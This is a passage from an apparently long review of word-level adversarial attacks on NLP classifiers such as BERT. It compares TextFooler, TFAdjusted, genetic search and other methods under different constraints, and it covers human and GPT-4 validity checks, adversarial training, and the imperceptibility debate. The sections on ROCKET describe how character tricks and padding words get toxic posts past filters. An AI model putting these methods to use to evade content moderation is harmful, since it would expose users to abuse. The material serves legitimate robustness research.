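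The TextFooler figures in this comparison come unchanged from the 2020 paper, but some of the BERT-Attack figures differ from their source. Li and colleagues reported that BERT's accuracy on SNLI was 7.4% after BERT-Attack, while Chen and colleagues give 5.73%, which is also their figure for the untrained version of their own attacker.

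## How much of the reported success comes from loose limits?

The well-known attacks differ in too many ways for their published success rates to show how much any one limit matters. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its limits until people generally agreed that the altered texts preserved the original meaning. The attack's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on all five datasets tested.

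### Four kinds of constraint

In the definition that Morris and colleagues propose, an attack must meet its constraints as well as its goal. They illustrate each of their four kinds of constraint with an alteration of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it:

| Constraint | Requirement | Alteration that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
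| Grammaticality | No new grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unaltered | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

A text can meet one constraint and break another. In the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning but substitutes only four characters, so most limits on edit distance would allow it. Rewording the line with "gonna" can keep the meaning, but the word looks odd next to "thee".

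The constraints an attack must meet depend on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker, for example, needs grammatical text. The setting matters too, because a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework may look suspicious in an academic paper. The definition gives researchers a shared vocabulary, but their success rates are comparable only if they also use the same constraints and thresholds.

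### The audit

Morris and colleagues next checked whether TextFooler and the genetic attack met the constraints their designers claimed. For each pair of passages, ten crowd workers saw the original beside the altered version, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's successful examples averaged 3.28, and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

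One successful TextFooler attack changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Earlier surveys often asked people only whether two texts were similar. Morris and colleagues think this makes word-substitution attacks look better than they are, because people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words.

The averages don't show how many of the successes were valid, because the minimum of 4 is meant for individual texts. An attack with an average of 3.28 could still have produced many texts that meet that minimum.

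LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's successes and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as putting "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick". Across 3,115 altered texts, the count of that error rose from 20 to 294.

For the suspicion test, workers saw a mix of original and altered sentences from MR, the film-review dataset, and judged which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. They recognised 81% of the originals as real but also judged 43% of the altered sentences real, so they often noticed TextFooler's changes but also often missed them. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, later surveyed 378 people about the validity and naturalness of such attacks.

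### From ratings to thresholds

People can't rate every candidate while an attack is running, so Morris and colleagues looked for cosine thresholds to use instead. They asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence, grouped the word pairs by cosine similarity, and chose 0.9 as the minimum. That allows an angle of up to 26 degrees between two word vectors, compared with 60 degrees for the minimum of 0.5 that they report for TextFooler.

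They fixed the word threshold at 0.9, ran the attack at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ratings for 100 altered texts at each. They chose 0.98, where workers agreed on average that the altered texts kept their meaning. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* now recommends deriving thresholds from human ratings.

The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses TextFooler's search method with these two thresholds and rejects any change that adds an error LanguageTool can find. Morris and colleagues ran both attacks on BERT, and then reran TFAdjusted with one of its three constraints removed at a time. These are the success rates in percent:

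| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word limit | No sentence limit | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 11.6 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 9.0 |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 | 15.4 |

The quality of the altered texts improved. The average meaning rating rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB and from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR. On Yelp it rose from 3.05 to 3.94, which is just below the proposed minimum. Workers' accuracy at spotting altered MR sentences fell from 69.2% to 58.8%.

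The word limit had the largest effect. Removing it restored between 56% (on MR) and all (on IMDB) of the lost success. On IMDB the attack did slightly better than the original TextFooler, which makes sense because TextFooler has its own word limit. With the sentence limit of 0.98 still in force, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of the IMDB reviews. A high sentence limit alone therefore does little to stop the attack, as one might expect when encoders often score antonyms as highly as synonyms.

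Removing the grammar check from TFAdjusted raised the success rate by less than two percentage points on every dataset. TFAdjusted's reported rate of grammatical errors is 0% because LanguageTool found none, but Chiang and Lee showed that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms.

### Same limits, different search methods

Jin and colleagues had compared TextFooler with the genetic attack under different limits, so TextFooler's higher success rate was no proof of a better search method. Morris and colleagues therefore ran both search methods under both sets of limits, with BERT as the victim model and 1,000 texts from MR:

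| Limits | Greedy search (TextFooler) | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TFAdjusted | 10.6%, 27 queries | 12.0%, 4,432 queries |
| TextFooler | 91.1%, 77 queries | 95.0%, 3,226 queries |

Genetic search succeeded slightly more often under both sets of limits, but it needed 42 times as many queries under the loose limits and 164 times as many under the strict ones. Changing the search method changed the success rate by 1.4 or 3.9 points, compared with more than 80 points for changing the limits.

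A better search method therefore can't explain TextFooler's earlier lead. Morris and colleagues attribute the lead to TextFooler's looser limits. The size of the effect makes this convincing, although the differences in goal and victim model may also have contributed.

The advantage of genetic search is less certain. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR is 86.6% in one experiment in the same paper and 91.1% in another. This 4.5-point difference is larger than either gap between the search methods.

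Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, ran a broader comparison. They combined several search methods with three sources of replacement words, each with its own limits. One source was the counter-fitted embedding space with a minimum word cosine of 0.9, and the others were the HowNet and WordNet databases. For BERT on MR, the success rates in percent were:

| Search method | Counter-fitted space | HowNet | WordNet |
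|---|---|---|---|
| Word ranking, as in TextFooler | 17.0 | 53.6 | 54.0 |
| Greedy over all words | 20.6 | 78.6 | 59.4 |
| Beam search | 21.8 | 81.2 | 65.8 |
| Genetic search | 21.8 | 80.0 | 65.6 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8 | 82.4 | 65.4 |

TextFooler's method ranks the words only once. The full greedy method reconsiders every word at each step. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best texts (eight here) instead of one.

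The source of substitute words mattered more than the search method. Particle swarm succeeded on 21.8% of texts with the counter-fitted space and 82.4% with HowNet. The gap between the best and worst search methods in the table was 5 percentage points with the counter-fitted space and 29 with HowNet, which offered many permitted texts. Comparing search methods under very strict limits can therefore make them look more alike than they are.

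Yoo and colleagues also found little reason to use genetic search. Across 15 combinations of victim model, dataset and word source, it beat beam search in only one and used more queries in 11. In the earlier experiment, genetic search had a modest win over a fast but fairly weak method.

Some researchers criticise papers for comparing attacks under unequal limits. One 2019 paper claimed that its attack beat the genetic attack, but the new attack had no constraint to preserve meaning. Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* that the problem continued. They re-evaluated eight attacks in two standard search spaces, one designed for success and the other for changes that are hard to notice.

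### Which text the attack compares with

TextFooler's sentence limit is looser than its threshold suggests, because the attack compares each altered sentence with the previous version instead of the original. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, measured how much this matters. They attacked BERT on AG-News and on short Yelp reviews, and changed the comparison before changing the thresholds:

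| Minimum word cosine | Minimum sentence cosine | Compared with | AG-News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | – | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The sentence limit in its original form lowered TextFooler's success rate by only 1 to 4 points. Comparing the altered text with the original at the same threshold lowered it by another 60 points on AG-News and 41 on Yelp. Much of TextFooler's reported success on these datasets therefore depended on a software detail that readers couldn't infer from the threshold.

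These results also cast doubt on Morris and colleagues' suggestion that TextFooler's texts received better ratings in their audit than the genetic attack's because TextFooler has a sentence encoder. If the encoder blocked as little on their datasets as on these two, it probably doesn't explain the better ratings.

Hauser and colleagues also estimated how many successes were valid. Crowd workers rated individual word changes in context on a scale from 1 to 7, and accepted 24% of TextFooler's, meaning that they gave them an average above 5 ("somewhat agree"). If a text is valid only when every change in it is acceptable, and the changes are independent, then

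share of valid successes = Σ p(i) × vⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successes that change i words and v is the share of changes that people accept. With v = 0.24, a text with one change has a 24% chance of being valid, but a text with three has a chance of only 1.4%. The estimates were about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. This is the basis for the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning.

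Hauser and colleagues argue that the independence assumption makes their estimates too generous, partly because several acceptable changes in one sentence can add up to an unacceptable one. But the assumption could also make the estimates too harsh if some texts are easier to alter well than others, because the good changes would then cluster in those texts. In the extreme case, 24% of texts would contain only good changes, so 24% of the successes would be valid.

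Hauser and colleagues claim in their title that BERT is robust, partly on the basis of a defence they introduce. The defence makes eight random variants of each incoming text by swapping words for near neighbours, then adds up the model's scores for all eight. Together with extra training, this reduced TextFooler's success rate to about 4% on both datasets. However, they ran the attacks against the model without this step and applied it afterwards to the finished examples. They acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system, and leave that test to later work.

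### Are the strict limits too strict?

A low success rate under strict limits may mean that the model is robust, or that the attacker had almost no replacements to try. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) argue in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that the limits in Yoo's counter-fitted space are too tight for useful research. At a minimum cosine of 0.9, the average word in that space has 0.72 permitted replacements. Words with at least one replacement have 2.63 on average, which implies that only about 27% of words can change. At these averages, two or three words of a ten-word sentence could change, and the attacker would have fewer than 50 texts to test.

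With so few options, a clever search does little better than a random one. Berger and colleagues tried replacing words at random, keeping any change that helped, until the label flipped or the attempts ran out. Within the limits, this succeeded 17.3% of the time on MR, about the same as TextFooler's method. Without the limits, it succeeded 98.7% of the time but changed more than a third of the words.

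They also conclude that the models must be brittle if substituting one of three very similar words is often enough to flip a label. The overall success rate can still be low, because most words had no permitted replacement to test.

Strict limits can also reject good replacements. Morris and colleagues publish ten attacks chosen at random from MR, of which TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. Most of the rejected changes were bad, such as "beautifully articulated portrayals" becoming "terribly jointed portrayals". But TFAdjusted also failed on a review where TextFooler had only changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". That change flipped the classifier's label from negative to positive, and many readers would probably accept the new wording. Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 exclude changes that their own workers had accepted.

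Because the similarity thresholds come from averages, they can be wrong for individual substitutions. A word pair with a cosine similarity of 0.85 may be a perfect match in one sentence, while swapping a pair at 0.92 may make another sentence ungrammatical.

Morris and colleagues changed the sentence encoder as well as the threshold. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), while TFAdjusted uses a version of BERT trained to judge similarity. A cosine threshold of 0.98 may be stricter with one encoder than with another, so the drop in success can't be attributed to the higher threshold values alone.

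Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, show how much the encoder matters. They reran both attacks against RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, using USE, BERTScore or an encoder of their own called SPE. Five annotators then judged up to 100 successes from each combination, and Herel and colleagues multiplied the success rate by the share of texts that passed. For film-review sentences, the results were:

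| Attack | Encoder | Success rate | Success rate after human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | USE | 96.4% | 41.5% |
| TextFooler | BERTScore | 92.7% | 38.9% |
| TextFooler | SPE | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| TFAdjusted | USE | 0.3% | Too few to check |
| TFAdjusted | BERTScore | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| TFAdjusted | SPE | 12.6% | 11.8% |

TFAdjusted almost never succeeded with USE. With SPE, it succeeded on 12.6% of sentences, and the annotators accepted nearly all of the resulting examples, so the strict version with USE must have been rejecting many valid ones.

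The results for TextFooler with SPE are harder to reconcile with the idea that models are fairly robust to attacks that preserve meaning. Even after the human check, the attack succeeded on 61.4% of film-review sentences and 36.7% of Yelp reviews. Morris and colleagues report a 10.6% success rate for TFAdjusted on the same kind of film reviews.

Different standards of judgement explain part of this gap. Herel and colleagues told annotators to ignore grammar and asked them whether two texts had a similar meaning, a kind of question that Morris and colleagues consider too lenient. A text with an average score of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, halfway between "disagree" and "agree", was accepted. SPE also has an advantage on these datasets because it combines classifiers whose training data include film and Yelp reviews labelled by sentiment. This makes it partly a second sentiment classifier,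 and it might be worse at detecting changes of meaning in other tasks.

The human check also helps test Hauser's estimate of 4%. With USE, about 8% of TextFooler's successes on Yelp passed, which is fairly close. On film-review sentences, 43% passed. The estimate may therefore be about right for the kinds of text Hauser and colleagues studied, but it shouldn't be applied to word-substitution attacks in general.

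Loosening the limits can also change the correct label, which is a more serious problem than awkward wording. Zang and colleagues, who designed the particle-swarm attack, found in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) that looser limits raised the genetic attack's success rate. But under those limits, people gave the original label to only 59.5% of the successful SST-2 texts against one victim model and 56.5% against another, where random guessing between the two labels would give 50%.

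### Does training on the altered texts help?

Adversarial training adds altered texts, with their original labels, to the training data in the hope that the model will resist similar attacks. Jin and colleagues reported that it made models more robust, while Alzantot and colleagues found no effect.

Morris and colleagues suspected that the quality of the altered texts might affect training. From the 9,595 training sentences in MR, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. They added each set to the original data and trained five BERT models per dataset from different random starting points. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Wrong labels in some of TextFooler's examples could explain the lower accuracy, for instance if a review calling a film "baffling" were labeled positive.

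Neither set made the models significantly more robust. Robustness varied widely between starting points and even between stages of training, so Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and gotten a lucky result.

Hauser and colleagues' results suggest that the dataset and the training method matter too. TextFooler's success rates against their models were:

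| Training | AG-News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| TextFooler's examples added once | 56.2% | 95.1% |
| New adversarial examples made during training | 34.5% | 59.5% |
| Important words swapped for neighbours, without an attack | 52.4% | 29.8% |

Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data once helped considerably on AG-News but not at all on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues think this is because Yelp reviews are easier to attack, so the examples contain smaller changes and the model learns less from them. On Yelp, 26% of the examples differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG-News. The comparison with generating new examples during training is not quite fair on Yelp, because they ran out of computing time before the model trained that way had finished learning.

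A drop from 85.0% to 56.2% is probably too large to be chance, though the results table doesn't report the spread across training runs. These models were also tested against TextFooler with its original loose limits, so some of the improvement may be resistance to odd or meaningless substitutions. That resistance would be useful against spam, but it is weaker evidence of how well a model understands ordinary synonyms.

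Recent work still leaves doubts about random variation. *destroR* (2025) compared three kinds of adversarial training on five Bangla models, and every attack succeeded least often against models trained on all the altered texts combined. But the experiments used a single random seed, and the only check that the altered texts kept their meaning was an encoder similarity threshold.

### Newer attacks and victims

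Most tests of the strict limits used BERT or models of its generation, so the low success rates don't show how current language models would do under the same limits. Studies of larger models often report better-quality attacks. For *TF-Attack* (2024), which targets large language models, ten crowd workers labelled 93% of the original IMDB reviews correctly and 87% of the altered ones. This suggests most altered reviews kept their original label, but before averaging, the researchers discarded ratings that differed widely, which may have removed some of the doubtful cases.

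*PromptRobust* (2023) attacked the instructions given to language models instead of the texts to be classified. It adjusted the settings of each attack to preserve meaning, and five volunteers then found at least 85% of the altered instructions acceptable. This suggests that careful settings can produce acceptable changes, although instructions may be easier or harder to alter than film reviews.

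Attacks on misinformation classifiers have done much worse. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a contest entry that combined several attack methods, human evaluators found that only 11% of the altered texts preserved the meaning. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), 7% preserved the meaning, 63% changed it, and 30% were nonsensical. Nearly all the texts in that evaluation came from attacks on an adversarially trained RoBERTa model, which may have required more drastic changes. In *AtomEval* (2026), one way of rewriting claims fooled a BERT-based fact-checker 90.0% of the time, but the rate was only 15.1% when the rewritten claim also had to be valid.

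## Do human readers accept the successful examples, and must the change go unnoticed?

Researchers who design attacks rarely ask many readers to judge the altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed the human evaluations in fifteen papers that introduced attacks. Three papers had none, two didn't give the number of participants, and eight used between two and six people. Only the papers on the genetic attack (20 participants) and TextBugger (297) used more, and TextBugger's participants judged the naturalness of single words rather than whole sentences. The review also lists ten participants for the audit by Morris and colleagues, but that may be the number of ratings per pair of texts, not the total number of people.

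### A survey of 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues then ran a much larger survey of their own. They took nine word-level attacks from TextAttack, with the default settings, and ran them on film and business reviews from IMDB, MR and Yelp. The victim was DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. They recruited 200 of the 378 participants through a paid survey platform and the rest through LinkedIn and university networks. The questionnaire had three parts:

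- Participants saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time. They labelled each one positive or negative, answered whether it respected the rules of grammar, and rated the clarity of its meaning from 1 to 4. They also judged whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it, and in the second case marked the words that looked changed.
- They saw four more altered texts, along with the number of changed words in each, and had to pick out exactly that many.
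- They saw the same four texts beside the originals, and judged whether the alteration had added grammar errors and whether it preserved the meaning, from 1 ("No") to 4 ("Yes").

The main results for each attack were:

| Attack | Reader gave the dataset's label | Reader suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
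| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA (faster genetic attack) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA (another genetic attack) | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22% of the unaltered texts, which came from the same pool of successfully attacked reviews, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

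Those 17 points could mean different things. Suppose that a share q of the alterations reversed the sentiment, and that readers misjudge every kind of text at the same rate r = 0.1122. The expected disagreement is then

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

and setting this equal to 0.2814 gives q = 0.22. Alternatively, perhaps no alteration reversed the sentiment, but some left the text so garbled that readers had to guess. Guessing is right half the time, so garbled texts would have to make up 44% of the total to produce the same disagreement. The questionnaire had no "can't tell" option, so the labels alone can't separate these explanations. The difference matters because a classifier that changes its label after a real reversal is correct.

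Much of the difference between attacks seems to come from where they get their replacement words. The three that use a masked language model (BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack) are among the four lowest in the first column. Readers assigned the dataset's label to texts from TextFooler and FGA, which use counter-fitted vectors, almost as often as to unaltered texts.

In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants marked 60.33% of altered texts as computer-altered, but also 21.43% of unaltered ones. With equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, they would be right 69.5% of the time. That is almost exactly the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler, although Dyrmishi and colleagues contrast their findings with overly optimistic earlier studies.

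When participants knew how many words had changed, they found 52.38% of them. Picking words at random would have found roughly 23%, judging by how heavily the texts were altered, so readers can often see where a substitution is.

### How much the amount of change matters

The survey deliberately included texts with anywhere from 0 to 40% of their words changed, so heavily altered texts are overrepresented. About a third of the TextFooler texts in the first part had 35% to 40% of their words changed. Guo and colleagues found that TextFooler's successful attacks against BERT on MR changed averages of only 11% to 15% of the words. The attacks' usual output may therefore look less suspicious than the survey suggests. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, which gave them an advantage in the comparison.

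Readers were more suspicious of texts with more changes, and found their meaning less clear and less well preserved. But the amount of change had no significant effect on whether readers gave the dataset's label. This is plausible, since one antonym can reverse a review's sentiment while several synonyms can leave it unchanged. A limit on the perturbation rate may therefore make altered texts look more natural without making them more valid.

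Participants were more likely to suspect altered texts whose meaning they found less clear. They suspected 86.8% of those they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the rate for unaltered texts.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers found grammar errors more often in texts they believed to be original, and conclude that errors do not make a text seem unnatural. This strange result may come from a coding error. Participants were asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, but the analysis seems to treat "Yes" as a report of errors. Participants suspected 44.6% of the texts for which they answered "Yes" and 73.0% of those for which they answered "No". If "Yes" meant that the grammar was fine, they were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect.

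This interpretation would also explain two other puzzling results. First, readers seemed to find fewer errors in texts with more changes, while LanguageTool found more errors in them. Second, BERT-Attack had the lowest error rate when readers saw its texts alone (23.7%) but the highest rate of added errors when they also saw the originals (55.4%). CLARE had the opposite pattern, with 53.8% and 16.4%.

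The survey covers only the sentiment of English texts of up to 50 words. English proficiency had no clear effect on the labels people chose, but people with professional proficiency suspected 64.6% of the altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers.

### How the question affects the answer

An attack can change much of a text's meaning without changing the label readers give it. Readers gave the dataset's label to 86.8% of the texts from the Kuleshov attack, but rated how well those texts preserved the original meaning at 2.09, where 2 means "somehow". Texts from PWWS got the same meaning score, but readers gave them the dataset's label 12 percentage points less often.

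The gap is even wider between studies. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used human judges to check whether successful examples stayed close enough to the original in meaning. Only about 18% of TextFooler's successes passed, which cut its success rate from 98.8% to 17.8%. In the Dyrmishi survey, about 86% of examples kept the dataset's label. The two studies used different texts, but the difference in what they asked people probably explains much of the gap. More of the texts Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested would probably have passed if the judges had been asked whether they were "similar" to the originals, a wording that Morris and colleagues criticised in earlier surveys.

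Readers' judgments also depend on whether they see the original. On its own, "See the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" would pass as human writing. Only someone who knows that the original began with "Skip" can tell that the advice has been reversed. Asking whether a text sounds natural can therefore miss the worst failures of validity. Showing both versions reveals the reversal, but it also draws attention to small changes that an ordinary reader would not notice, especially if the researcher highlights them.

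The last choice is where the correct label comes from. Dyrmishi and colleagues used the dataset's label, which counts against the attack whenever the label was doubtful to begin with. A fresh human label for each original would avoid this, but one reader per text is not enough. If two readers each make independent mistakes on 11.22% of texts, they will disagree on

2 × 0.1122 × 0.8878 = 19.9%

of them, even if nobody has altered anything. A better design would have several people label the original and several others label the altered version, then compare the two majorities. An option for "unclear" would show how many labels were guesses.

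### Language models in place of readers

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have started asking language models instead. Guo and colleagues, who designed the LBA attack, had GPT-4o label their altered texts and report whether it fully understood them. They also asked ten volunteers to label texts from two of the datasets:

| Dataset | GPT-4o correct on originals | GPT-4o gave LBA's texts the true label | Volunteers gave LBA's texts the true label | GPT-4o "fully understood" LBA's texts |
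|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 38.0% |
| AG-News | 89.4% | 87.4% | – | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% | – | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% | 90.6% | 68.0% |

The original labels mostly still fit the altered news items and long reviews, but much less often the altered short sentences of MR. If GPT-4o's labels are right, LBA's success rate on MR falls from 90.7% to about 60% (0.907 × 0.662) when an attack counts as successful only if the original label still fits the altered text.

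The MR results also support the survey's finding about the amount of change. TextHoaxer, a rival attack, changed 21.6% of the words and LBA changed 14.0%, yet GPT-4o gave the true label to almost the same share of their altered texts (66.1% for TextHoaxer and 66.2% for LBA, a difference of less than one text). LBA's search made the changes smaller without making the altered texts noticeably more valid.

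However, GPT-4o's labels may be wrong. In the same paper, LBA fooled a version of GPT-4o on 71.7% of MR texts when it attacked that model directly. The texts that GPT-4o judged had been made to fool BERT, but some may have fooled GPT-4o too. A wrong label from GPT-4o may therefore reflect its own mistake rather than a change in meaning.

The volunteers provide only a rough check, because the 50 texts they judged per attack and dataset were made with a larger query budget. Similar averages on different texts don't show that people and GPT-4o agree about individual texts. Guo and colleagues also report neither volunteer labels nor a "fully understood" rate for the original texts. The 15.5% for AG-News is therefore hard to interpret, since GPT-4o may not rate many of the original news items as fully understood either.

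Zhou and colleagues use a language model to compare meanings instead of assigning labels. GPT-4 sees both texts, with the changed words marked, and scores their consistency from 1 ("completely different") to 5 ("identical"). It gave a score of 1 when an attack changed a director's "little enthusiasm" to "much enthusiasm". Success rates after checks by people and by GPT-4 were fairly close:

| Attack | Reported success | After human check | After GPT-4 check |
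|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Faster genetic attack | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |

The average BERTScore was at least 94.7% for every attack, so it gave no warning that most of these texts would fail.

GPT-4's scores matched human scores exactly 72% of the time and were within one point 99% of the time. Zhou and colleagues treat the second figure as evidence of high credibility, but a one-point difference can change the success rate substantially. They rescored the attacks with TinyLlama, a small model they had trained on about 12,000 of GPT-4's judgements. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR was 93.9% with no filter, 50.3% with a minimum score of 2, and 16.0% with a minimum of 3. A judge whose scores are always within one point of human scores could therefore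 still produce a success rate three times too high.

The trained judge can also act as a constraint during the attack. Averaged over four attacks on MR, the results were:

| Constraint | Success rate | Success rate after GPT-4 check | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack's own limits | 86.2% | 25.6% | 2.9 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder similarity of at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% | 3.4 |
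| Trained judge's score of at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 34.1 |
| Trained judge's score of at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 64.9 |

When the attacks required a minimum score of 3 from the trained judge, they found more texts that GPT-4 accepted than they did with their own limits. The requirement seems to have steered the search towards better candidates as well as filtering out bad results at the end. However, the comparison favours the trained judge, because it was trained using GPT-4, which also graded the results. Even so, GPT-4 rejected more than a quarter of the successes, so a different judge, preferably human, should check the final texts.

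A high meaning score is also a stricter requirement than an unchanged label, because a news item can reverse its meaning and keep its topic. Requiring a minimum score of 3 cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT on AG-News from 93.3% to 5.9%. This drop doesn't mean that nearly all the altered items had the wrong topic, since GPT-4o gave the true topic to between 73% and 87% of the altered AG-News items from the five attacks that Guo and colleagues compared.

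### Must the change go unnoticed?

Many researchers still treat imperceptibility as part of the definition of an adversarial example. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires it and enforces it with automatic measures because human judges are too expensive. Guo and colleagues also include it in their definition, yet one of their showcase examples changes "top notch" to "top buttocks" in a review praising a restaurant's service. The review is still positive, so the example is arguably valid, but the change is obvious.

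"Imperceptible" can refer to appearance or to meaning, a distinction made in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020). A one-letter misspelling may be hard to see, while a good synonym looks different but means the same thing.

Dyrmishi and colleagues want human perception to be a main criterion of success. They argue that an effective attack on a system that interacts with people must produce text that is both valid and natural. Fake news, for example, must get past a filter and then convince readers. In one published attack, the altered story referred to "Donald Hobo", which would be unlikely to convince readers even if it got past a detector.

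Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue nearly the opposite in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*. In their view, someone posting abuse wants it to get past the filter and be understood, and it doesn't matter if readers notice the odd spelling. They therefore treat fooling the detector, preserving the harmful message and using few queries as an attack's main goals, and small changes and good writing as secondary.

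To imitate such attackers, they built ROCKET, which needs no special knowledge of language models. It inserts spaces or stray characters into words, deletes, swaps or replaces letters, and adds distracting words. They compared it with published attacks on ten security datasets, and three annotators scored how well the harmful message survived, from 0 to 2. The success rates and edit distances below are for HSOL, a set of offensive tweets, and the message scores combine two datasets of toxic comments:

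| Attack | Success rate | Message preserved (0–2) | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 0.87 | 11 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 0.35 | 22 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 1.03 | 19 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 1.98 | 1,083 |

BERT-Attack often got past the filter by removing the abuse, which the attacker wants to keep. ROCKET kept nearly all of the abuse but changed about 50 times as many characters, mostly by adding the word "peace" 180 times to tweets that average 14 words. A limit on edit distance would therefore reject ROCKET and accept BERT-Attack, even though ROCKET served the attacker's purpose best and BERT-Attack served it worst.

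ROCKET's texts also had a perplexity 98% lower than the originals, which would normally suggest more fluent writing. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because the language model had seen a lot of informal text in training. The repetition is a simpler explanation, because after the first few copies of "peace" the next one is easy to predict.

*Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) provides further evidence that people disguise words by changing characters. It extracted more than 600,000 such changes from text that people had written, and attacks using them succeeded against BERT 82.7% of the time on average. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character attacks out of their survey because readers notice them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. That makes sense if the change must look natural, but it excludes a method that real attackers commonly use.

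The two positions overlap, and both require the attack to preserve the message. Chen and colleagues accept that fluent spam and fake news get better results, and object to giving fluency priority only when it conflicts with the other goals. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker and the system. The remaining disagreement is mostly about naturalness and depends on who reads the text.

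Gilmer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018. They distinguish people who cooperate with the attacker, people who are neutral, and people the attacker must deceive, such as security guards. They looked for a real system whose attacker had to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. A less noticeable change may help an attacker avoid blame or use a method for longer, but an attacker who can't make one can usually make a larger change or start from a different input.

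Researchers have been slow to change how they evaluate attacks. *Q-FAKER* (2025) tests a newer attack on four of the security tasks that Chen and colleagues assembled, but still measures quality by sentence similarity, perplexity and added grammar errors.

### Spam, a plagiarised essay and a shared file

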